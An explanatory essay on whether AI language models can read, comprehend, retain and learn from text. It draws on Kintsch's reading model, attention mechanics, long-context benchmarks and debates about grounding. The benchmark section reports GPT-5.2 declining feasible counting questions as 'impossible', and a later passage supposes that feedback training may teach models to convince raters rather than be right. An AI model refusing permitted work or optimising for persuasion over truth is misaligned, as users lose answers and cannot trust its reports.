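# Can current AI systems read, comprehend and learn from text as a complete general agent would, and what is missing?

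## What does it take to read, understand and learn from a text?

Reading comprehension is the ability to understand a written text and connect it to what one already knows. Psychologists study it in people, and AI researchers study it in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most of these models can answer hard questions about a document a user gives them, but most retain nothing from it after the session ends. Someone who reads to learn wants to do more than answer questions about a text and then forget it.

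A hospital laboratory buys a type of blood analyser that its technician has never used, and she reads the 200-page manual. Page 30 explains how to calibrate the machine, which sets its scale: load the reagent (the chemical that reacts with the blood), insert a sample of known strength and press start. Page 80, in a chapter on storage, warns that reagent straight from the refrigerator reacts slowly and should stand for half an hour before calibration. The warning does not mention page 30, but she sees that it changes the procedure there. A month later, every glucose result one morning is too high. She remembers the warning and works out that a colleague calibrated with cold reagent. The weak reaction set the scale wrongly, so the machine's readings were too high once the reagent warmed up. That afternoon, a doctor sends down fluid from a patient's knee. She notices that the manual covers only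 blood and urine, so she holds the sample back and looks for the manufacturer's guidance on other fluids.

Her dealings with the manual break down into six steps:

1. **Take in.** She gets the words, tables and diagrams off the page.
2. **Comprehend.** She works out what the manual describes, including how page 80 bears on page 30.
3. **Connect with prior knowledge.** She already knows that cold slows chemical reactions and what calibration is for.
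4. **Retain.** The warning is still with her a month later.
5. **Use.** She traces a fault that the manual never described.
6. **Choose what to read next.** She sees where the manual stops and looks for the text that goes further.

This list is a working definition of what a complete general agent does with a text. "Complete general agent" here means a single system that reads, understands, keeps and uses what it has read, and chooses what to read next, without people retraining it between the steps. Some researchers start from much longer lists of cognitive abilities. The list includes the sixth step, which could be called research rather than reading, because a reader who can't tell where a manual stops will apply it to cases it doesn't cover, such as knee fluid. The steps don't run in strict order, since readers draw on what they know while they are still comprehending a text. They get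 separate entries because a system can manage one and fail at another.

### How people understand a text

*Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020), which applies ideas from psychology to machine reading, calls the construction-integration model the most influential computational account of human reading. The psychologist Walter Kintsch introduced it in *The role of knowledge in discourse comprehension* (1988). The model is based on the idea that readers represent a text at different levels.

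The surface level is the exact wording. Readers mostly remember it only for the latest clause, according to Graesser and Zwaan. The textbase is the meaning the text itself expresses, separate from its wording and divided into small units called propositions, such as "cold reagent reacts slowly" or "standing comes before calibrating". The situation model is the reader's representation of what the text describes: the bottle, the refrigerator, the machine and its scale, and how each affects the others. Building it takes prior knowledge, because a text almost never states everything.

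Kintsch and Rawson, in *Comprehension*, show the difference with two sentences from a text on the heart. The sentences explain that blood can flow from the upper chambers down into the lower ones through openings in the walls between them, which are called valves because they open in one direction, like trapdoors. A reader can get every proposition right, repeat the sentences by rote and report correctly that they are about valves. But without a picture of how the chambers lie, the same reader can't draw correct conclusions about how a heart works. Similarly, the technician could recite page 80 and still have no idea why the glucose results are high.

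Kintsch proposed that readers get from words to a situation model by applying "dumb" rules, which produce several possible meanings, and then discarding the meanings that don't fit the context. Older theories relied on what Kintsch and his co-authors call "smart" rules, which use a ready-made framework to pick the right meaning at once. Such rules have to be complex, and they break easily when the context changes. *Sentence Memory* (Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues, 1990) illustrates Kintsch's proposal with a sentence about money lost when a masked gunman robbed a bank. In the construction phase, the reader's rules produce both meanings of "bank", the financial institution and the river bank. In the integration phase, activation spreads through the network of propositions. The financial meaning gains activation because it has strong links to the money and the gunman, while the river bank has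 no such links and drops out.

The arithmetic is simple enough to follow. Kintsch and colleagues took a two-sentence text: Nick decides to go to the movies, and he looks at the newspaper to see what is playing. They split it into 38 elements across the three levels and wrote the strength of the link between each pair into a 38-by-38 table, the coherence matrix C. Every element starts with an activation of 1/38. The program multiplies the list of activations A by C, rescales the result so that it sums to 1, and repeats:

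A(new) = C·A ÷ (sum of the entries of C·A)

After seven rounds, the numbers had almost stopped changing. One of the most active elements was "going to the movies" as a familiar kind of outing, the only element the researchers had added to those from the text. They then gave the model test sentences and added up the activation each one received. An original sentence scored 347, a paraphrase 300, the plausible inference that Nick wanted to see a film 256, and a sentence about Nick going swimming 153. That ordering matches how readily people accept such sentences as ones they have read. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers found the link strengths by trial and error, and some other settings destroyed the fit. The mechanism is at least explicit, unlike those in most theories of understanding.

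In Kintsch's model, the settled network of elements, links and activations is the reader's memory of the text. Understanding the text and storing it in memory are therefore one process, which matters a great deal for the comparison with machines.

The account also explains why page 80 is hard. Readers link ideas in working memory, which relies on a short-term store that holds only about four chunks of information. Kintsch and Rawson write that a reader forms no new association between two ideas unless both are in working memory together during reading. So the technician has to recall page 30 while she reads page 80. This is almost automatic for readers who know the field, because years of practice have built what Kintsch calls retrieval structures, which make relevant knowledge available at once. Novices have to make a deliberate effort, and they too easily settle for a decent textbase and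 skip the rest.

Readers also don't draw every conclusion as they read. They typically infer causes but not consequences. If a text mentions dark clouds and then a downpour, they conclude that the clouds brought the rain, but if it mentions only the clouds, they don't necessarily predict rain. The technician may well have read the warning without working out that cold calibration would push later results *up*. She could work that out once she saw the high results, and that still counts as having understood page 80.

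Rival theories agree that readers build a situation model and disagree mostly about how its parts are connected. *A Review of Mechanistic Models of Event Comprehension* (2024) compares Kintsch's account with the event-indexing model, in which the reader repeatedly merges a small model of the current events into a larger running one, and the causal network model, which relies mainly on inferences about causes. Zwaan and Radvansky (1998) report that many researchers equate understanding a text with building a coherent situation model. *Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding* (2019) proposes the same goal for machines, describing understanding as constructing a representation of the objects in a situation, their properties and relations, and what results from them.

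### People misread and forget

Real readers miss more than the technician in the example does, even when someone has told them what to look for. In *Validation of illustrated texts* (Frick and Schüler, 2026), adults read short stories and judged whether each sentence fitted what came before. In one story the main character sees some men playing cards, and a later sentence has the same men playing chess. Across three experiments, participants overlooked 40% or more of the inconsistencies. They overlooked even more when a picture conflicted with the text, which is a concern for anyone relying on a manual full of diagrams. The participants were online volunteers with little at stake. A technician with patients to think of would presumably read more carefully, since how carefully people check depends on their goals.

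Readers can miss an error in a text even when they know the correct fact. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* recounts the experiment by Erickson and Mattson that gave the "Moses illusion" its name. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people tend to answer "two", although they know that it was Noah. Participants missed the error in questions like this 52.3% of the time, even after a warning that some questions might contain distortions. People are also poor judges of their own comprehension. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein asked readers to search for contradictions between neighbouring sentences, and some who found none still rated their comprehension as high.

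Kintsch's model can explain such misses. *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text* simulates them by making readers believe too strongly in the overall interpretation they have already formed, or in what they believed beforehand, even if the rest of their comprehension works normally. A technician who is sure she knows how to calibrate an analyser could read past page 80 for this reason. Richter and Singer (2017) also find that readers often fail to revise their understanding of a text when they should.

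Readers forget different parts of a text at different rates. Kintsch and colleagues drew on an experiment by their co-author Susan Zimny, in which people read short texts about everyday routines and then said which test sentences they had seen before, either at once or up to four days later. They showed memory for the exact wording only in the immediate test. Their memory for what the text had stated faded over the four days but did not vanish, while their memory for the situation it described held steady. The researchers warn that forgetting rates depend on the material and the task. The situations in these texts, such as a trip to the cinema, were also very easy ones. In *Forgetting rates of gist and peripheral episodic details in prose recall*, people who heard two brief stories had lost some of both the gist and the details a month later, and the details faded faster.

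So the fair standard for a machine is human performance, not perfect recall. The technician doesn't remember the whole manual and doesn't need to, because she can look things up in it. She does need to remember that it said something about cold reagent, and why that mattered. A system that can recite page 80 word for word has shown very little, because people forget the wording first.

### How a language model meets the same manual

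Kintsch used machine learning to represent the knowledge that readers bring to a text. Latent Semantic Analysis, the method Kintsch and Rawson describe, places each word in a space of many dimensions, using only the contexts in which words occur across a large collection of documents. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same direction in that space, "doctor" and "physician" score 0.61, while "telephone" and "justice" score 0.01. The method ignores word order, so it represents "wait, then calibrate" and "calibrate, then wait" identically. Language models also represent words as lists of numbers learned from text, but they take word order into account.

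Software first cuts the manual into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list. At 400 words a page, the manual has 80,000 words, which become somewhat more than 100,000 tokens. These go into the model's context, which is the text and images it can use while producing an answer. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says the context of its flagship models can hold up to a million tokens, which is enough for several copies of the manual.

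The model then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Most layers contain an operation called attention, which moves information from one token to another. From each vector the model computes a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what kind of information would be relevant to this token, the key what the token has to offer to others, and the value the information itself. Say the model is processing the word "calibrating" on page 80, with query q. The weight that it puts on an earlier token with key k₁ is

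exp(q·k₁/√d) ÷ (sum of exp(q·k/√d) over all tokens so far)

where q·k is the dot product of the two vectors and d is their length. The weights add up to 1. The model mixes the values in those proportions and merges the result into the vector for "calibrating". If the calibration step on page 30 gets a large weight, then page 30 becomes part of how the model represents page 80.

This looks a bit like Kintsch's integration, in that related elements shape one another. But the links in Kintsch's example came from the researchers' own analysis of the text, while a language model computes new ones at every layer. In the usual design, attention also runs only backwards, so page 80 can't affect how the model processes page 30. The model combines the two pages when it reaches page 80, or later, when it writes its answer. Unlike the technician, who has to recall page 30 within a limit of four chunks,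 the model still has the whole page available, though its attention weights on that page may be small. This doesn't settle whether the model forms anything like a situation model, which researchers dispute.

The model outputs the probability of each token on the list coming next. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. It would generate a full explanation of the high glucose readings one token at a time.

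The model's weights, which number in the billions, determine the queries, keys and values and everything else in the calculation. Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, sets these weights. The developer runs the model over a vast body of text, and at each position the model predicts the next token. If it gave the token that came next a probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is about 0.1 for a probability of 90% and 4.6 for 1%. An automatic procedure then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. The model can pick up some chemistry this way, without anyone teaching it the subject, because knowing some chemistry helps it predict the next word in a chemistry text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of texts or tasks. Anthropic and others use it to turn a bare text predictor into a helpful assistant.

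After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed, however many times a user pastes in the same manual. Some experiments let the weights change. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (The Rio Times, 2026) describes one from November in which a model edited some of its own weights. The newspaper found no independent replication, and each session started again from the original weights.

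### Two routes to knowledge

A language model can therefore know about cold reagent either from its weights, because similar information appeared in training, or from the manual in its context. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes the context as a "working memory", separate from the data that the model trained on. The comparison helps, but the context is much larger than a person's working memory, and however much work the model does on the manual, its weights are unchanged when the session closes. In Kintsch's account, by contrast, people form a memory of a page through the work of understanding it.

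Here is what each route could in principle contribute to the six steps.

| Step | Context | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Take in | Holds the whole manual, up to the size limit | Absorb it only if someone trains the model on it |
| Comprehend | Supplies the pages to relate to each other | Supply the ability to relate them |
| Connect with prior knowledge | Supplies what is new | Supply the chemistry and the general idea of calibration |
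| Retain | Until the session ends | For good, but only after further training |
| Use | Within the same session | In any later session, if the training worked |
| Choose what to read next | Shows what the manual covers | Supply a sense of what it ought to cover |

The routes work together for the first three steps, and a model with the manual in its context has at least the ingredients that the technician has. They stop working together at retention. The context takes in new text immediately but then loses it. The weights last, but changing them requires a training run, which can also damage what the model knew before (catastrophic forgetting). The usual workaround is a memory system, which is more like the technician's notebook than her memory. This software saves notes outside the model and later puts some of them back into the context.

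The sixth step takes more than stored knowledge. The model itself would have to detect that neither the manual nor its training covers the knee fluid, and it would then need the harness to fetch the manufacturer's guidance. The harness is the program around the model that supplies its tools, manages its context and carries out its actions.

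## How well do models comprehend a text put in front of them?

Suppose a model has the whole manual in its context and someone asks it a question whose answer follows from the text. The model doesn't have to remember anything after the session or choose what to read next, so the question mostly tests comprehension. Researchers have built tests like this for years, but models have often scored well on them without comprehending much.

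The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), released in 2016, became a model for later tests of reading comprehension. Crowd workers read short Wikipedia passages and wrote more than 100,000 questions whose answers appeared word for word in the passage. By 2018 the best systems matched the human score. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) had already shown that high scores might mean little. Jia and Liang added a sentence to each passage that resembled the question but left the right answer unchanged. For example, a system correctly named John Elway as the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. It switched to Jeff Dean when the added sentence said that a quarterback of that name had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Across sixteen published systems, the average score fell from 75% to 36%. The systems had largely been picking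 out sentences that shared words with the question.

### Why longer texts are harder

Today's models have little trouble with a short text. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) hid two facts among unrelated sentences and asked a question that needed both. At about 2,000 tokens, every frontier model tested (the most capable on the market) gave the right answer and cited the right lines at least 98% of the time.

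Longer texts can be harder to comprehend because they contain more sentences that could be mistaken for the relevant one, and the evidence may be spread far apart. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that accuracy drops in longer contexts even when the model has found everything it needs. Fiction.liveBench, as described by Epoch AI, isolates this effect by asking the same 36 questions about 30 stories at different lengths, from a version with little beyond the key details up to the original.

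The first popular test for long texts was the needle in a haystack, in which the tester plants one out-of-place sentence in a long document and asks the model to find it. This turned out to be too easy. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, found the sentence every time in 128,000 tokens of text, but a later version of the same model did badly on a test about novels.

That test was NoCha, introduced in *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024). Readers wrote 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books they had read, nearly all of them novels from 2023 and 2024. The two claims in a pair are almost identical, but one is true and the other false. The model gets the whole book, 127,000 tokens on average, and judges one claim at a time. It gets credit for a pair only if it judges both claims correctly, so guessing yields 25%.

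One pair of claims on the NoCha website is about the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*. The true claim is that a character called Nusis, despite her skill, can't work out what type of portal a certain key opens, and the false claim is that she can. Both seem plausible, and no single sentence about Nusis and portals shows which is true. The reader has to have understood that the "key" is actually the cure for a poison.

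The best model, GPT-4o, judged 55.8% of pairs of claims correctly. It was right on about 77% of single claims, but it often got only one claim in a pair right. Karpinska and colleagues had a second set of readers judge 152 single claims, and the readers agreed with the official answers on 97.4% of them. If the readers' mistakes were independent, they would get about 95% of pairs right.

For 121 of the pairs, the researchers also recorded how much of the book a reader needs to judge them. The leading commercial models averaged 59.8% on pairs that one or two sentences could settle, 47.6% on those that required a longer passage and 41.6% on those that required the whole book. The exact gaps are uncertain because the subset was so small. Irrelevant text also lowered accuracy. Claude 3 Opus scored up to 44.5 percentage points lower when it received a whole collection of short stories instead of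 just the story in question, though Google's Gemini models were barely affected.

All of these models date from 2024, and their makers have replaced them several times since, so the scores are out of date. The design is still one of the best available.

### One fact, two questions

NoLiMa, short for "No Literal Matching", removes the clue that SQuAD systems relied on, which was wording shared between the question and the text. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which a long stretch of irrelevant text contains the sentence "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House." The question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer it, a model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

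The text says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, but it doesn't mention Dresden. To conclude that Yuki has been to Dresden, the model has to know from its weights that the opera house is there, and infer that someone who lives next to a building has been to the city where it stands. A technician asks this second kind of question when she asks why her glucose results are high and the manual talks about reagent from the refrigerator.

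The task is harder because the question normally comes after the text, so the model processes the sentence about Yuki before anything indicates that Dresden will matter. The vector for "Semper Opera House" may already contain information about Dresden. If it doesn't, the model has to connect the opera house to Dresden when it processes the question.

The attention formula shows why length should reduce accuracy more on the second question. As an invented example, suppose that in one attention calculation the right token's score (q·k/√d) beats every other token's by 12 when the wording matches, but by only 8 when it doesn't. Among 1,000 other tokens, the right one gets 99% of the weight in the first case and 75% in the second. Among 32,000 others, it gets 84% in the first case but only 9% in the second. A real model performs many of these calculations across its layers and can make up for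 a weak one, so these figures don't predict its performance. But NoLiMa (2025) suggests that a problem of this kind occurs, and its results fit that explanation. Of 12 models that did well on texts under 1,000 tokens, ten lost more than half of their short-text score at 32,000 tokens. GPT-4o, one of the two exceptions, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

Small models still show the same pattern. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 30.6% on NoLiMa at 4,000 tokens to 4.0% at 32,000. On a more conventional question-answering test, it fell only from 85.2% to 75.4%. For a somewhat larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, adjusting how attention treats the position of each token raised the NoLiMa score at 32,000 tokens from 17.2% to 29.1%. So part of the problem seems to be how the models direct their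 attention, rather than missing background knowledge.

Jia and Liang's trick also still works to some extent. *UNREAL* (2026) reports a NoLiMa experiment in which the right passage was always present, along with irrelevant ones. Scores fell further when the irrelevant passages came from a search for the question than when they were random.

Banerjee and colleagues tested frontier models on an extended version of NoLiMa, with texts of up to a million characters (roughly 200,000 tokens), and required them to cite the lines that support each answer. In one example, line 1,284 mentions that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is who can't eat brandade, a dish that contains fish. The answer "Stuart" earns full credit only if the model also cites line 1,284. When an answer depended on two planted sentences, models often cited only part of the evidence, and a test that scored only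 the answers would have marked these responses correct. Models also did worse at supporting their answers when a planted sentence contradicted common knowledge.

### Adding up a whole document

In NoCha and NoLiMa, most of the text is irrelevant to any one question. Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) designed *Oolong* so that nearly every line matters. In the synthetic half, the model receives a long list of short texts, such as phone messages, each with a date and a user number. It must then answer questions such as which category is the most common, or whether spam became more frequent after a certain date. Each text is easy to classify on its own, and the researchers removed the few that two weaker models both got wrong. The score for a numerical answer is multiplied by 0.75 for each unit of error, so a count that is off by three scores 0.42.

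These are the scores of four models, in percent, by the length of the list in tokens:

| Model | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |

The models were failing to pick out the relevant messages and add them up. An accumulation of small classification errors doesn't explain most of the failure, because scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points when Bertsch and colleagues printed the correct category next to every message.

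In the last row of the table, GPT-5.2 scores lower than the older GPT-5 because it declined to answer much more often, describing the task as impossible or intractable. At 256,000 tokens it attempted only 32% of the questions and got 52.8% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% right. At the same length, Gemini 3 Pro used up its output allowance while still reasoning on 45% of the questions and never answered them. A good part of the drop in scores therefore comes from models declining to answer or reaching their output limit, which better training might fix without improving comprehension.

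The other half of OOLONG uses transcripts of real Dungeons & Dragons games, which run four or five hours per episode. Fans counted the dice rolls and spells by hand. GPT-5 scored 58.7% on questions about one episode and 36.5% on questions about three.

This result should count only partly against the models as readers. Nobody who watched the show could say from memory how many dice rolls there were, and the fans had to keep a tally. OOLONG also has no human score for comparison. It is still a good test of whether a model can use a whole document, an ability that anyone who asks for a summary of customer complaints takes for granted. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that frontier models still have room to improve on the synthetic half, and that performance starts to fall at around 40,000 tokens when a model reads the whole document at once. Beyond that length, a smaller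 model in the same experiment that split the document among several copies of itself matched GPT-5.4.

### Reading or remembering?

A high score on a reading test can also come from memory. The test is contaminated if the text, or the questions and answers, were in the model's training data. Famous books are the worst case, because the training data contains study guides, reviews and plot summaries as well as the books themselves.

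*Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) compared book summaries that models wrote from memory with ones they wrote from the full text. The study used 25 classics, which are certain to be in the training data. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote five plot summaries of every book from its title and author, and five more from the full text, with instructions to ignore anything they already knew. The same two models then compared each summary from memory with each summary from the text, 25 pairs per book, and judged which was more complete. A book's score could range from −25, if the full-text summary was always judged more complete, to +25, if the summary from memory always was.

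On average, summaries written from the full text were preferred to summaries written from memory, and many books scored below −20 (negative scores favor the full text). But memory did better for some books, including *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy*, where Gemini's summaries from memory scored between 19 and 25. Summaries from memory also won most comparisons for *Ulysses*, and some combinations of writer and judge favored them by a wide margin for *The Count of Monte Cristo*, which is close to half a million words long.

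Fu and colleagues conclude that remembering a text sometimes works better than reading it. The scores fit that conclusion, but some of them have more mundane explanations. Some of Gemini's full-text summaries of *The Divine Comedy* were incomplete. The judges were asked only which summary contained more and didn't have the book to check against, so an invented scene could have counted in a summary's favor. However, the researchers looked at samples for four books themselves and mostly agreed with the judges. Both models are also well behind current ones.

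The more serious problem is that the winning summaries may draw on what the model already knew about *Hamlet*. No one can make it ignore that knowledge, so a good summary from the full text doesn't show that the model got it from the text. Any test on a famous book measures an unknown mixture of reading comprehension and prior knowledge.

The obvious remedy is to test models on texts they can't have seen. NoCha therefore uses recent novels, but these stop being new once a later model trains on them, so Karpinska and colleagues keep most of the test private and have promised to add new books. Changing the names in an old novel is a poor substitute, because when they showed GPT-4 Turbo extracts altered in this way, it recognised the originals and pointed out the changes. Their results also hint at how much stored knowledge can help even with a new book. The commercial models got 56.4% of pairs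 right for historical fiction but only 38.8% for fantasy and other speculative fiction, in which the author makes up the rules. The speculative books were longer on average, but length can't fully explain the gap, because the models also did better on historical fiction than on contemporary novels, which were shorter.

Another remedy is to ask the same questions without the text, or "closed-book", and see how much the score drops. *SagaScale* (2026), a test on full-length novels, includes a closed-book run. Bertsch and colleagues asked three recent models their Dungeons & Dragons questions with the episode number but no transcript. The best single run got 6 of 100 questions right, and these looked like lucky guesses. But a closed-book run can underestimate what a model remembers, because pages of a book may trigger recall that its title does not.

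A stricter method, used by Banerjee and colleagues, is to make the text contradict what the model knows. If the answer follows the text, it can't have come from memory. A good test would combine all of these methods and ask the model to cite the lines that support its answer. Such a test would not settle the separate dispute over whether right answers amount to understanding.

### Where current models succeed and fail

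The broadest comparison across lengths is *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 26 models in May on texts of 8,000 to a million tokens. It averaged each model's results over the whole range, giving more weight to longer texts. Raising the maximum length from 128,000 to a million tokens lowered the models' overall scores by 24.3% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 8.5%, and the worst model lost 60.5%.

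The losses depended heavily on the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 98.3 on in-context learning, where it had to label new items based on many labelled examples, but its score for retrieving the right item from a long conversation fell from 85.0 to 49.7. Scores also fell sharply for finding passages relevant to a question, but less for answering questions about computer code. Huang and colleagues cut out the middle of the text for models with contexts shorter than a million tokens, so part of the decline is due to pages that those models never received.

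Retrieval has since improved quickly, at least by the companies' own figures. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported results on MRCR, the same type of retrieval test. The model gets a long artificial conversation containing eight very similar items, such as poems on one topic, and has to return a specified one, such as the second. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on those of 512,000 to a million. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%. OpenAI reports the best score at any effort setting.

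They also cover only one kind of reading. MRCR is the only test under "Long Context" in OpenAI's announcement, and a model could get a perfect score on it and still miss the point of a novel. Bertsch and colleagues think MRCR measures basic counting rather than reasoning. GPT-5.2 did very well on MRCR but much worse than its predecessor on OOLONG. It would be more informative if laboratories published their new models' scores on NoCha, or on any other test where the answer depends on a whole book.

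A current frontier model should find almost any fact stated outright in the technician's manual, which is a little over 100,000 tokens long. It will probably also find the warning about cold reagent when the question shares no words with it, although the evidence for this is thinner, because most of the published NoLiMa declines come from older or smaller models. When an answer depends on both page 30 and page 80, it is worth asking for page numbers, since models sometimes cite only half of their evidence. A question such as how many of the warnings concern temperature is still risky at this length, and the model may refuse to answer or run out of room before it finishes. CL-bench, a test from Tencent and Fudan University, is harder still, because the model has to learn something new from a document and then apply it.

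## Do correct answers show that a model understands?

Suppose a model answers the technician's question correctly, explaining that the glucose results are too high because a colleague calibrated the analyser with cold reagent, and citing pages 30 and 80. The model may have understood the manual, or only produced the words that someone who understood it would write. Researchers disagree about which is true. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which language-processing researchers split about evenly on whether learning from text alone could give a model any real understanding of language.

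Part of the disagreement is about the word "understand", which people use for at least three different claims. The first is that the model tracks what the text describes. For example, its internal state records that the reagent is cold, and this record changes once the model reads that the bottle has stood on the bench for half an hour. The second is that the model's words refer to things, so "reagent" in its answer refers to the chemical in the bottle. The third is that the model experiences the meaning of what it reads, as the technician presumably does.

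Tracking matters most for learning from a text. The technician finds the fault by working out what was cold, when it warmed up and what that did to the scale. A system that can do this can use the manual whether or not it experiences anything. But the classic arguments against machine understanding are mostly about reference and experience rather than tracking.

### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle published his Chinese room argument in 1980 in response to programs that answered questions about short stories. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a story and questions in Chinese and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which characters to hand back, going only by their shapes. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he has no idea what the story is about. A computer following the same rules does nothing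 more than he does, so Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, follow it in his head and still not understand Chinese. Some critics respond that his head would then contain two systems, only one of which speaks English. Neither side has convinced the other, because each relies on an intuition that the other doesn't share.

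The argument gives no reason to expect a model to fail at anything, because Searle assumes that the man in the room answers questions about the story perfectly despite what he lacks. The argument is most persuasive as a case that the system has no experience, because readers imagine being the man and notice that the story means nothing to him. No reading test can settle whether a model has experience, since a system without any could still pass.

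### From a Chinese dictionary to an octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a machine can mean something in themselves, and not only to the people who read its output. He called this narrower question the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his example of a learner who has to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Looking up a character only leads to more characters, never to the things they stand for.

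Unlike Searle, Harnad thought that machines could overcome the problem. He proposed connecting some symbols to the senses through representations that resemble what the sense organs receive and others that pick out the features of a category. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with GPT-4, he distinguishes this direct grounding from indirect grounding, which works through words. Someone who knows horses and stripes by sight can learn what a zebra is from a description. So Harnad's view allows a learner to learn a lot from text, provided that some of its words are already connected to the senses.

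Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a similar objection to language models in 2020. In their story, two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and one day it cuts the cable and starts answering in one castaway's place. The argument behind the story has four steps:

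1. Meaning is a relation between words and communicative intent, which is what the speaker wants to get across and usually concerns something outside language.
2. A model trained only on text receives the words and nothing else.
3. The words alone don't contain enough information to recover the intents behind them.
4. So the model can't learn meaning, and its use of language will eventually diverge from that of people who know what they are talking about.

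Based on step 4, Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would fail when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it had never come across a coconut. But Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that by 2023 language models often gave plausible answers to such questions. Step 2 also doesn't apply to the many models now trained on images as well as text.

But the prediction could fail without making the octopus's messages meaningful. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, therefore dispute the first step. They take Bender and Koller to be assuming that words get their meaning from the things they refer to, and they give counterexamples. "Justice" and "aphid-sized accordion" both have meanings but no object to point at. Postage stamps do exist, but one could also be made of clear glass or be larger than a house. Nobody has considered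 all the possible stamps, so the concept can't consist of a link to them. According to Piantadosi and Hill, something is a stamp, roughly, if someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to get the letter delivered, so the meaning of "stamp" lies mainly in how it relates to "payment", "letter" and "delivery". Philosophers call this its conceptual role.

Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can teach such relations because people's concepts shaped it. Similarly, one can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. Piantadosi and Hill also cite work on colour. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe one such experiment, in which researchers showed GPT-3 a few colour names with the numerical codes that screens use for them. The model performed well at giving codes for other colours, so it seems to have learned from text how colours relate to one another.

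Piantadosi and Hill concede that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut, and that reference is part of the meaning of some words. Their reply shows that a model could learn much of meaning from text, but it doesn't show that the model's words refer to anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that indefinitely many networks of concepts are internally consistent. Something has to connect the right one to the actual world, just as an unlabelled underground map needs something to show which city it belongs to.

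### How a text-trained model's words might refer

Coelho Mollo and Millière derive two conditions for reference from philosophical theories of how brain states come to be about things. An internal state has to carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire. It also has to have acquired the function of carrying that information through learning or selection. This history makes error possible. If a neuron evolved to detect edges, it misfires when it responds and there is no edge, whereas smoke has no function it could fail to perform.

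They argue that a language model can meet the first condition through other people. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still refer to it because they learned the word through a chain of speakers that leads back to the material itself. A model that learns from human text joins that chain. *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes a similar argument to Mandelkern and Linzen, who suggest that models may inherit reference from the community whose text they learn from.

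The second condition is harder to meet. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting the next token, whether the sentence is true or false. But many developers then have people rank the model's answers, partly on truthfulness, and adjust the weights to make highly ranked answers more likely (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that after this training, a false answer is a failure at something the model was trained to do, so its internal states can misrepresent the world. They think adding images to the training is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet the condition. A system that only learns to match images with captions connects one set of internal representations to another, and nothing in its training rewards truth.

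One objection to this step is that raters reward answers they *believe* to be true, so the training may have taught the model to convince people rather than to be right. Training on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that runs, would avoid the problem in a few domains. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that reference is what matters here but considers the problem unsolved.

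There is a respectable but contested case that the words models produce refer to things in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière make clear that they aren't claiming models understand anything, since neurons can represent edges without understanding them. Whether the words refer makes little difference to how well a model answers questions about the manual. But a model that knew reagents only from text might well fail to identify the right bottle in the refrigerator, as the octopus would fail to identify a coconut.

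### Looking for the story inside the model

Piantadosi and Hill argue that a model's architecture and training data aren't enough to show what it has learned, and that researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. One tool for this is a probe, a small program that tries to read a particular fact off the model's vectors. Researchers keep the model's weights fixed, train the probe on texts where they know the facts, and then test it on new texts. The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one could follow the story by itself and find the right answer even if the model hadn't.

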